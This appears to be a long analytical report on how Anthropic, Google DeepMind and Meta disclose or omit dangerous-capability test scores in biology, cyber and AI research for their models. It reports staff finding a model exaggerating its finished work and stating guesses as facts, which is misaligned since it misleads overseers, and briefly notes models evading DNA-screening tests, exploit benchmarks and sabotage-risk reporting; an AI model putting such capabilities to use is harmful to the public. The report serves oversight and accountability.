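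This assessment includes only one of the four public biology tests, VCT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 also included VCT, and Anthropic amended that card two days after publication to credit the Center for AI Safety's contribution. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its version of the test to support the settings that control how much newer models think, and reported the two earlier models' scores on both the old and updated versions.

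| Model | VCT, old version | VCT, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 0.58 |

The update reverses the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for CB-1. That seems right, but it also means that VCT no longer distinguishes between the company's best models. They all score far above Anthropic's threshold, which is the human experts' average, and would also exceed OpenAI's higher threshold. The Mythos 5.1 cell is marked R because Anthropic describes a change to the model settings but none to the questions or grading.

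Anthropic handles refusals differently from OpenAI. It took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. These scores should reflect the model's knowledge more accurately, though this version still occasionally refused. Anthropic does not identify which scores came from it. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, which cannot be right because some used the earlier one. The VCT score may therefore come from a slightly different model from the one Anthropic released.

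Two other tests at the CB-1 level are not public. In the long-form virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio and two consultancies, the model plans every step of obtaining a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. The other test, from SecureBio, asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, but even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires meeting them for all ten.

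Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test. It doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically, and it says the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail. It still reported the Mythos 5.1 result alongside these criticisms, much as OpenAI did with the two biology tests it retired in the Astra card.

For CB-2, Anthropic uses two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, which also supplied OpenAI's test on virus shells. In the first, the model uses measurements of some RNA sequences to predict those of others and to design new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of this group on prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. In the second test, the model predicts which altered virus shells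 will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 beat Anthropic's threshold, which is the score of a standard protein model used without adjustments.

Mythos 5.1 passed at least one bar on each of the two CB-2 tests. Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold because of what people found when they worked with it. Experts who developed attack scenarios with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. The reviewers also found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and doses that the model had guessed. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to extend a user's weak plan instead of challenging it.

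One exercise fits that conclusion less well. Five PhD-level biologists, each working with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this is some evidence that the model is approaching it, but the evidence is weak because there were only five teams and the specialists were not necessarily the rare experts that the threshold describes.

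Anthropic argues that its automated biology tests are necessary but not sufficient, because they are short, are designed to draw out particular skills, and can miss a general improvement that speeds up all biological research. These criticisms are fair, and they apply to VCT as much as to the private tests. But they mean that the decision depends on judgement, which is getting harder. In June, Anthropic (2026) called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new weapons. It therefore restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology, even though it judged that the model fell short of the threshold.

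*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with the November model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never says what number would have put it above. This is the main drawback of dropping fixed thresholds, because nobody can check in advance what result would change the decision.

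ProtocolQA, WMDP and BioLP-bench do not appear in the Mythos 5.1 risk assessment. A later chapter on how useful the model is for life-science research has an item headed "Protocols", but the heading does not identify the test. If it is ProtocolQA, it should have a note beside its table cell, like the WMDP score in OpenAI's Astra card.

### Cyber

The cyber section of the Mythos 5.1 card has four capability tests, of which ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public. Anthropic built the other two, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The OSS-Fuzz test takes its name and targets from a public Google project for finding bugs in open-source software, and Anthropic developed the Firefox 147 test with Mozilla.

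Anthropic adopted two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because the older ones had become too easy. It writes on its security research site that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the model was released. Anthropic had to rely on searches for unknown flaws, which make good demonstrations but are hard to compare between models. It then worked with the researchers who built the two tests.

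Epoch AI gives a similar account. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so it took newer tests to show how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. In this case, the change of tests made Anthropic's model look more dangerous, the opposite of what one would expect from a company hiding bad news.

This change led Anthropic to drop CyberGym. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic mentions it only in a parenthesis, as a test "retired from this system card due to saturation". It gives no score to support this, just as OpenAI gave no Astra score when it retired CVE-Bench. CyberGym was already absent from the previous card, where Anthropic lists five cyber capability tests for Opus 5: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and two new additions, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Cybench is in neither card's list of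 tests.

On **ExploitBench**, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards full control of the target program. When the testing software prompted it to continue after it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Across both conditions, it achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs (54%). Anthropic used the testing software provided by the benchmark's builders, so the cell is marked R.

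OpenAI used a different scoring method for Astra's 100%, so dividing 11.80 by 16 would not produce a comparable figure. Astra is probably the stronger model on this test, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

**ExploitGym.** Anthropic used the same official update as OpenAI and reports results under the two-hour limit and a six-hour limit. The scores appear only in a chart, where Mythos 5.1 scores higher than Mythos 5. After each successful attack, a language model checks whether the attacker used the flaw it was given, and Anthropic has each model judge its own attacks. Mythos 5.1's lead could therefore come partly from a more lenient judge, although the judging method had been validated against expert-reviewed cases. The cell is an R, with a note about the judge.

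Anthropic gives fuller results for its two in-house tests:

| Test and measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, share of trials with any progress | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, number of top scores | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model must find a flaw in one of about 830 starting points across 228 projects, and then turn it into an attack. The three models find flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models are much better at the second step. In Firefox 147, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser, and tries to run its own code. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time. Anthropic will probably drop Firefox 147 next if it applies the same standard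 it applied to CyberGym.

Changes to the in-house tests have been harder to follow. Anthropic introduced CyScenarioBench with Opus 5, then left it out of the cyber section for Mythos 5.1 without comment. It seems to have returned three weeks later with Opus 5.5. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026) lists it among the cyber evaluations in a summary of that release. The Opus 5 card also included attacks on simulated networks run by the UK AI Security Institute, and the Mythos 5.1 cyber section has none. Lack of time could plausibly explain both gaps, given how quickly these releases followed one another. Neither test has a column in the table, but if CyScenarioBench did, its Mythos 5.1 cell would be a D.

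Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that help with known attack techniques but still need people to carry out large operations. A model reaches the upper tier when it can run whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to this level. The public scores on the four tests inform the tier decision, but Anthropic does not tie the upper tier to a score on any of them.

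### AI research

Mythos 5.1 has no score on any of the five public tests of autonomy and AI research. Anthropic's explanation is that recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, so it no longer gives those tasks much weight and did not run them for this model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, from February, describes the tasks.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automation; in practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. A test like MLE-bench provides little evidence about either condition, because a model can win machine-learning competitions and still be poor at deciding what to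 research.

The most important evidence on the first condition is that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. They saw it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how much it had finished and ignore important instructions. Anthropic gives no individual examples in this card.

Anthropic also has an in-house test called CoBench, which gives the model the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in Anthropic's own systems. The model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. CoBench is probably closer to real research than any public test of AI research in the table, but no one else can run it because it is made of Anthropic's private records.

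The 85% threshold is a rare case of Anthropic saying in advance what score would be worrying. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on CoBench than Opus 5, while staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic suspects that a quirk of the test explains the mismatch. That may be true, but it shows that the company trusts its staff's judgment over the test score when the two conflict.

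To assess the second condition, Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one number, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, compared with 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. The error ranges overlap almost completely. Anthropic concludes that progress jumped with Mythos Preview and has since continued at about its earlier rate. The index uses internal results, so outsiders cannot recalculate it.

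Anthropic also measures the speed of its research directly, but it has redacted many of those measures from its public risk report as sensitive, so readers lack much of the evidence on whether progress has doubled. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold, citing an estimate METR had published days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, published in February, Mowshowitz supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process for judging such thresholds was breaking down.

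Outside testing provides a partial check. The Mythos 5.1 card quotes an assessment by METR, which agreed that the model probably could not fully automate long research projects. METR chose three tasks, none of them among the sixteen, and the quoted text includes no time horizon. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says it drafted the summary and Anthropic could then review and edit it.

### Anthropic's entries in the table

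The entries below describe the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September 2026. A dash means that the risk and cyber sections omit the test without comment.

| Public test | Mythos 5.1 | Note |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | R: 0.58 | Updated version; also in the Mythos 5 card |
| ProtocolQA | – | Unidentified "Protocols" item in the life-science chapter |
| WMDP | – | |
| BioLP-bench | – | |
| Cybench | – | |
| CVE-Bench | – | |
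| CyberGym | T | Already gone from the tests listed for Opus 5 |
| SEC-bench Pro | – | |
| ExploitGym | R: chart | Each model judges its own attacks; added with Opus 5 |
| ExploitBench | R: 11.80 of 16 steps | Full control in 222 of 410 runs; also in the Opus 5 card |
| SRE-Bench | – | |
| MLE-bench | – | Anthropic did not run its older automated research tasks |
| RE-Bench | – | Same |
| PaperBench | – | Same |
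| PostTrainBench | – | Same |
| METR's time horizon | – | The card quotes METR on other tasks |

The cells for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2, and the models before Opus 5, back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are still empty. The cells for the older models matter most for Cybench and ProtocolQA. If Anthropic reported either test in 2025, it has since either retired the test openly or dropped it without saying so, and only the first system card that omits the test can show which.

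### What Anthropic runs and does not report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states in its opening summary that the model matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This claim covers only reported evaluations, so it would still be true if the model did worse than its predecessor on an unreported test. The same sentence refers to an "internal evaluation suite", but Anthropic does not say in the summary whether that suite includes tests whose results it left out.

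The wording may simply be a careful way of pointing to the evidence. Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for Mythos 5.1, and the Opus 5.5 summary describes the results on prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) in a similar way. For Mythos 5.1, at least, the published results include a small exception to the headline. Anthropic writes that the model meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across its cyber suite, but on OSS-Fuzz it found flaws slightly less often, 78.7% of the time against 80.0%. Anthropic treats this as a tie, but readers can judge the difference for themselves because it published both figures.

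Anthropic has more results than it publishes. In its statement in the Mythos 5.1 card, METR says Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, covering this model and others. The card's chapter on general capabilities includes roughly 35. Most of the rest are probably ordinary coding and reasoning tests, unrelated to weapons or hacking. But the card does not list them, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic ran a test such as SEC-bench Pro and left out the result, or never ran it.

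Members of the US Congress have also had trouble getting details about Anthropic's testing. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs after security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar listed the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and types of evaluation those runs covered.

Anthropic sometimes discloses that it is withholding a result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz praised the model's 150-page system card as far more informative than Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that it described several tests without giving the results. This is frustrating for readers, but better than not mentioning the tests, because readers at least know that a result exists.

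Anthropic's risk reports handle omissions more systematically. They cover all of the company's models at once, and their public versions show where text has been redacted. In the February 2026 report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Staff and some outside reviewers could read the full version. The second reason is broad enough that it could cover a measure of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, which would be valuable to competitors but which the public would need to check the AI research threshold.

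Anthropic has shown some of these redactions to outside reviewers. For a pilot report in 2025, it gave METR the hidden text and asked it to comment on whether hiding it was appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026, mentions five passages that METR could read but the public could not. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix from the risk report, leaving only a line in the contents list. The system cards have no similar arrangement for outside review of unreported test scores.

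In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this disclosure, the most serious in the report. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, and revealed that it had built a model it has no plans to release. On AI research, it said it was less confident than before that the risk was low, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

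Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report because it revealed alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but on the condition that "we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The disclosures make that presumption more reasonable, since a company intent on protecting its image would be unlikely to volunteer the contractor failure. But they mostly concern Anthropic's conduct and safeguards, and they do not make up for missing test scores.

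The Mythos 5.1 card also varies by subject in how much detail it gives and how many public test scores it reports. It has about nine pages on AI research, which describe the model's weaknesses at length but include no score on a public test. The biology section runs to about sixteen pages and includes one. The cyber section is the shortest, at about seven pages, but includes two public tests, one described in enough detail for another company to attempt the same runs. Academics had also just produced harder cyber tests with Anthropic's help. Anthropic seems willing to publish scores on public tests while its models still have room to improve on them. VCT is the exception, because Anthropic still reports it even though its latest models' scores are almost level.

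## Google DeepMind's model cards and safety reports

Google DeepMind reports on a model in up to three places: a short model card that describes the model, a separate safety report that compares it with Google's thresholds, and a launch page for customers. Anthropic puts nearly everything about a model's testing into one long document. A reader who opens only one of Google's documents can get the wrong idea of which public tests Google runs.

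Google reported four of the sixteen public tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, at least three for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Since September 2026, it has advertised scores on three public cyber tests that its documents for those models did not include.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a public "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, Google committed to disclosing what its models can do and to being open about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

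A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google published the model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Fortune reported.

The reply did not really answer the complaint, which was about whether Google had published the results, not whether it had run the tests. Google may have thought that a preview did not count as a full release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released it only as an experiment. But anyone could use the 2.5 Pro preview, so any dangerous capabilities it had were available from the first day.

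Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised further reports on dangerous-capability tests, "including one coming soon". Google DeepMind removed that sentence from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May. It did publish results of such tests in the model card and a later technical report, but it seems not to have published a separate safety report until Gemini 3 Pro.

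### What Google tested in 2025, and what became of it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, listed the tests in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The table below tracks each test across the next two large models.

| Test for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public? | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, single-choice form | Yes | Chart | No score |
| LAB-Bench, three parts including ProtocolQA | Yes | Chart | No score |
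| WMDP, biology and chemistry | Yes | Unclear, perhaps in the chart | No score |
| InterCode-CTF, easy hacking puzzles | Yes | Retired | – |
| In-house hacking puzzles, medium difficulty | No | Retired | – |
| Hack the Box, hard hacking puzzles | Partly; the puzzles come from a commercial training site | Retired | – |
| "Key skills" suite | Method only | 11 of 12 hard challenges | Verdict only |
| RE-Bench, five of seven tasks | Yes | Chart | 1.27 |

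Google ran VCT in a single-choice form (listed as "VMQA" in the card), which makes correct answers much easier to guess than in the standard form. VCT's cell is therefore an A, although SecureBio may have supplied the easier form. RE-Bench's cell is also an A because Google left out two tasks that need internet access.

The card gave little detail on how Google ran the biology tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports with the STREAM checklist and credits Google with at most 5 of the 19 applicable items on any one test, counting partial answers. Anthropic's best result, for Claude Opus 4, was 11 of 23. Google based its biology conclusion mainly on experts' assessment of the model's answers. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, quotes Google's conclusion that no Gemini model "consistently or completely enables progress through key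 bottleneck stages".

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Google sets the alert threshold below the critical level to identify models that may reach that level before the next round of testing.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the most informative of Google's documents on these tests. The 25-page report explains how Google ran each group of tests. Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more general and leaves out most of the evidence.

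**Biology.** In the report, Google charts scores on three outside multiple-choice benchmarks but names only two in the text, LAB-Bench and VCT. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, especially on questions about DNA cloning, but not on VCT. The third benchmark may be WMDP, since the caption mentions chemistry and WMDP was the only one of the 2025 tests with chemistry questions. If not, Google dropped WMDP from this report without comment.

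Google, like Anthropic, does not consider high scores on such tests sufficient evidence of danger. It therefore relies more on open-ended questions, experts' attempts to misuse the model, and outside testers. These testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained people time but was of little help, or even harmful, to people with less training. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with language models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

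Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold for biology, although the model did better on LAB-Bench and no worse on VCT than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had passed that threshold. Deep Think is a version of the previous model that reasons for longer, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Between the two assessments, Google revised its policy to focus on the extra harm a model would cause in the real world instead of on its skills alone. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a reader who saw only the verdicts would think the newer model was less dangerous, which the test scores don't support.

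**Cyber.** Google said in a footnote that it had retired three of its four cyber tests because they "add little signal" beyond the key skills suite. The three are InterCode-CTF, the in-house puzzles and the Hack the Box puzzles, but the footnote does not name them or give their final scores. InterCode-CTF has no column in the table; if it had one, the Gemini 3 Pro entry would be T.

After the retirement, Google had no cyber test that outsiders could run. It has published the reasoning behind the key skills suite, which covers reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, but the challenges, which a contractor helped write, are private. The first version has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts still counted both because the shortcuts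 made the tasks only slightly easier.

That result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level because it completed none of the 13 challenges in a second version of the suite, each of which requires carrying out a whole attack in several stages. Google hoped to publish more about this version later.

The jump from 6 to 11 is partly due to a change in method. Gemini 3 Pro had web search, extra tools and longer limits, and Google warns against strictly comparing its results with those of older models. Google also mentions more attempts, but its appendix lists 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

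**AI research.** RE-Bench was Google's only test for its AI research threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each of five tasks, and Google kept the best result for most tasks. The model scored about twice as high as its predecessors on two tasks and about the same on the others. Google shows the scores in a chart and says their average was "substantially below" the alert threshold, but doesn't state that threshold in the text.

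### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Three months later, Google DeepMind published the nine-page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) without a new safety report. The card's dangerous-capability assessment takes up about three pages and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. That report explains the methods but has no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives a verdict on biology but no score. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". It described Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable", though still not complete enough to help an attacker through the critical stages. This sounds like a real increase in risk, and scores on VCT and LAB-Bench would have helped readers judge its size. Google writes that it carried out a full evaluation, so it probably had these scores.

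VCT and ProtocolQA are therefore both marked D for Gemini 3.1 Pro. WMDP is also missing, and is marked D either for this model or for the previous one. Saturation could explain some of these omissions, since the Epoch AI review by Ho and Berg found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, though VCT was not. Google might also have thought that a mid-cycle update needed less documentation, but it did not give either reason.

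The cyber entry has no score either. Google writes that the model is more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and still below the critical level, but doesn't report how many of the 13 multi-stage attacks the model completed. The same measure was the main evidence for the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

AI research is the exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 means matching a human-written reference solution. The card also gives Gemini 3 Pro's average, 1.04, which the text of the earlier report left out. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold, so that threshold must be above 1.27. A threshold that high is defensible because beating a reference solution on five short tasks is far from doing a researcher's job.

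### The Flash models

Google often assesses Flash, its line of smaller, cheaper models, by citing another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the Gemini 3 Pro report on the grounds that Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. This makes sense when the better-documented model is actually more capable.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September 2026, bases its safety verdict on the evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash, released a few weeks earlier. Google had found that 3.7 Flash reached none of the company's thresholds, and judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities.

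But Google released a second version of the model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, at the same time and promoted it for its ability to find vulnerabilities. i-SCOOP reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited a score of 86.2% on CyberGym. According to Android Authority, the cyber version also found 71% of the flaws in a broader test covering more than 20 programming languages, compared with 58.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model whose evaluation supports the safety verdict.

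The two claims need not conflict, because the verdict is about the ordinary 3.8 Flash. Google limits the cyber version to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers through its Fairwind Program. The index of model cards has no separate entry for the cyber version, so CyberGym gets a provisional L. Anthropic had just dropped CyberGym from its own model card because it considered the test saturated.

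### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Selected cyber defenders got it first, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as free of the usual guardrails. The model card and a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. Paying users got the model at about that time.

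Most users had the documents from the start, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the defenders had access to the model for almost two weeks without them. OpenAI handled a similar situation better in June with its preview card for GPT-5.6.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than the Gemini 3 Pro report, with sections listed past page 90. Its dangerous-capability sections are organised around two kinds of threshold, because the company's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, has "tracked" capability levels as well as critical ones.

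| Subject | Pages | What the headings show |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear | 21–32 | Assessments against critical and tracked levels, "Additional static evaluations", outside testing |
| Cyber | 33–39 | Assessment against the critical level, outside testing |
| AI research | 63–78, within "Loss of Control" | Assessments against both kinds of level, then a broader judgement on Google's own research |

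None of these headings names a test. "Static evaluations" usually means fixed sets of questions, which is the format of VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, so if Google still reports any of the three, the results are probably in that section. The section is only about a page long and follows the threshold assessments, which, together with the word "additional", suggests that Google now treats such tests as background and bases its decision on other evidence. It had already called them high-level signals in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

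In two headings on AI research, Google gives its conclusions that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Anthropic similarly moved from benchmarks to judgements about how its own staff work. RE-Bench may still appear in the threshold assessment a few pages earlier. If Google dropped it, that is probably because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already surpassed the human reference solutions on average, but whether the cell is a T or a D depends on whether Google said so.

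### SEC-bench Pro and the Gemini 4 launch scores

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, again offering it to cyber defenders first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reports that Google claimed the lead on three outside tests it ran with the model's guardrails off, including SEC-bench Pro, where the model scored 88.2%.

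On 30 November, Google's product page for Gemini 4 listed the same score, along with scores for Argon and a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. The figures below, including those for rival models, come from that page.

| Test | Argon | Carbon | Neon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 90.5% | 85.4% | 88.3% | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 54.8% | – | 42.4% | – | 34.5% |
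| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 71.0% | 70.7% (v2) | 68.0% | 66.0% (v2) | 67.0%; 67.1% (v2) |
| WebExploitBench v1.2 | – | – | 51.3% | – | – | 37.1% |

CWE-bench measures how well a model repairs flaws, so it has no column in the main table. The product page reports no test of dangerous biology. Its safety section describes Argon's safeguards in a few sentences and gives no scores.

No model card included the 88.2% score. On 23 November, almost four weeks after Carbon's first release, Google's index of model cards had no entry for Carbon or Neon. The Argon entry still had its October date, from before Carbon's release, so Google had not extended that card to cover Carbon. By the end of the month, Google had announced on the product page that Carbon was generally available. It may have published a card with that wider release, and if the card includes the score, the code will change.

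The coding rules don't fit this case neatly. The table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because it had no card. Carbon had no card on 23 November either, but Google has published its scores on two of the sixteen tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym. Carbon gets an L, the closest code, for both tests, with a note about the missing card. Neon gets an L for SEC-bench Pro.

The missing card matters more here than for a minor update. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that it reassesses later versions of a model that are materially more capable. Carbon scored almost 13 points higher than Argon on ExploitGym, which looks material. Google may well have done the assessment, but readers cannot see what it concluded about the skills it was advertising.

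The scores are also hard to compare with other companies'. Carbon leads Astra by 2.8 points on SEC-bench Pro, which is about five vulnerabilities if Google used the 183-vulnerability version that OpenAI ran, or about ten if it used the full set of 344. The product page does not give the version or the grading method. OpenAI added its own grading step, so if Google took Astra's 85.4% from OpenAI and graded Carbon with the public grader, the difference could come entirely from the grading. ExploitGym scores are also hard to compare because the page gives no time limit, and developers have run the test with different limits or none.

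ExploitGym is missing from Neon's comparison, although Carbon's largest improvement was on that test. The same omission in a system card would get a D. It is less significant on a launch page, which presents only selected results, but it is a reason not to rely on launch pages as the main record of a model's cyber skills.

### Google's entries in the table

The entries below use the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as updated on 27 June 2025, the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card of 19 February 2026 and the Argon documents of October 2026. Dashes and blanks mean the same as in OpenAI's table. "Open" marks a cell whose entry cannot be determined from the headings of the Argon report.

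| Public test | 2.5 Pro | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro | 4 Argon | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | A | A: chart | D | open | Single-choice form for 2.5 Pro, probably also for 3 Pro |
| ProtocolQA | R | R: chart | D | open | Part of LAB-Bench; the 3 Pro text does not list the parts |
| WMDP | R | R: chart, or D | D, or still missing | open | The third benchmark in the 3 Pro chart is unnamed in the text |
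| BioLP-bench | – | – | – | open | |
| Cybench | – | – | – | open | |
| CVE-Bench | – | – | – | open | |
| CyberGym | – | – | – | open | L for 3.8 Flash Cyber: 86.2% |
| SEC-bench Pro | | | | L: 83.4%, provisional | L for Carbon (88.2%) and Neon (90.5%) |
| ExploitGym | | | | L: 42.0%, provisional | L for Carbon (54.8%) |
| ExploitBench | | | | open | |
| SRE-Bench | | | | open | |
| MLE-bench | – | – | – | open | |
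| RE-Bench | A | A: chart | A: 1.27 | open | Five of seven tasks; the 3.1 Pro card gives 1.04 for 3 Pro |
| PaperBench | – | – | – | open | |
| PostTrainBench | | | – | open | |
| METR's time horizon | – | – | – | open | |

The two provisional entries for Argon will become an R or an A if Google also prints those scores in the safety report.

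## Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had tested the model for biological and cyber risks but published no results. A year later, it published a report of more than 150 pages on its next major model, Muse Spark, with scores on six of the sixteen public tests. The report also includes biology scores for Llama 4, which anyone had been able to download for a year.

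Meta published another detailed report for Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, but it released Muse Wonder in October with a model card and promised a full report later.

### Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta had disclosed more about Llama 3 in 2024. It published uplift studies and results on CyberSecEval, a public suite of security tests that it built and first released in 2023. CyberSecEval has no column in the table because the two parts that Meta still reports measure how often a model writes insecure code, which is a tendency that causes accidents rather than a skill an attacker would use.

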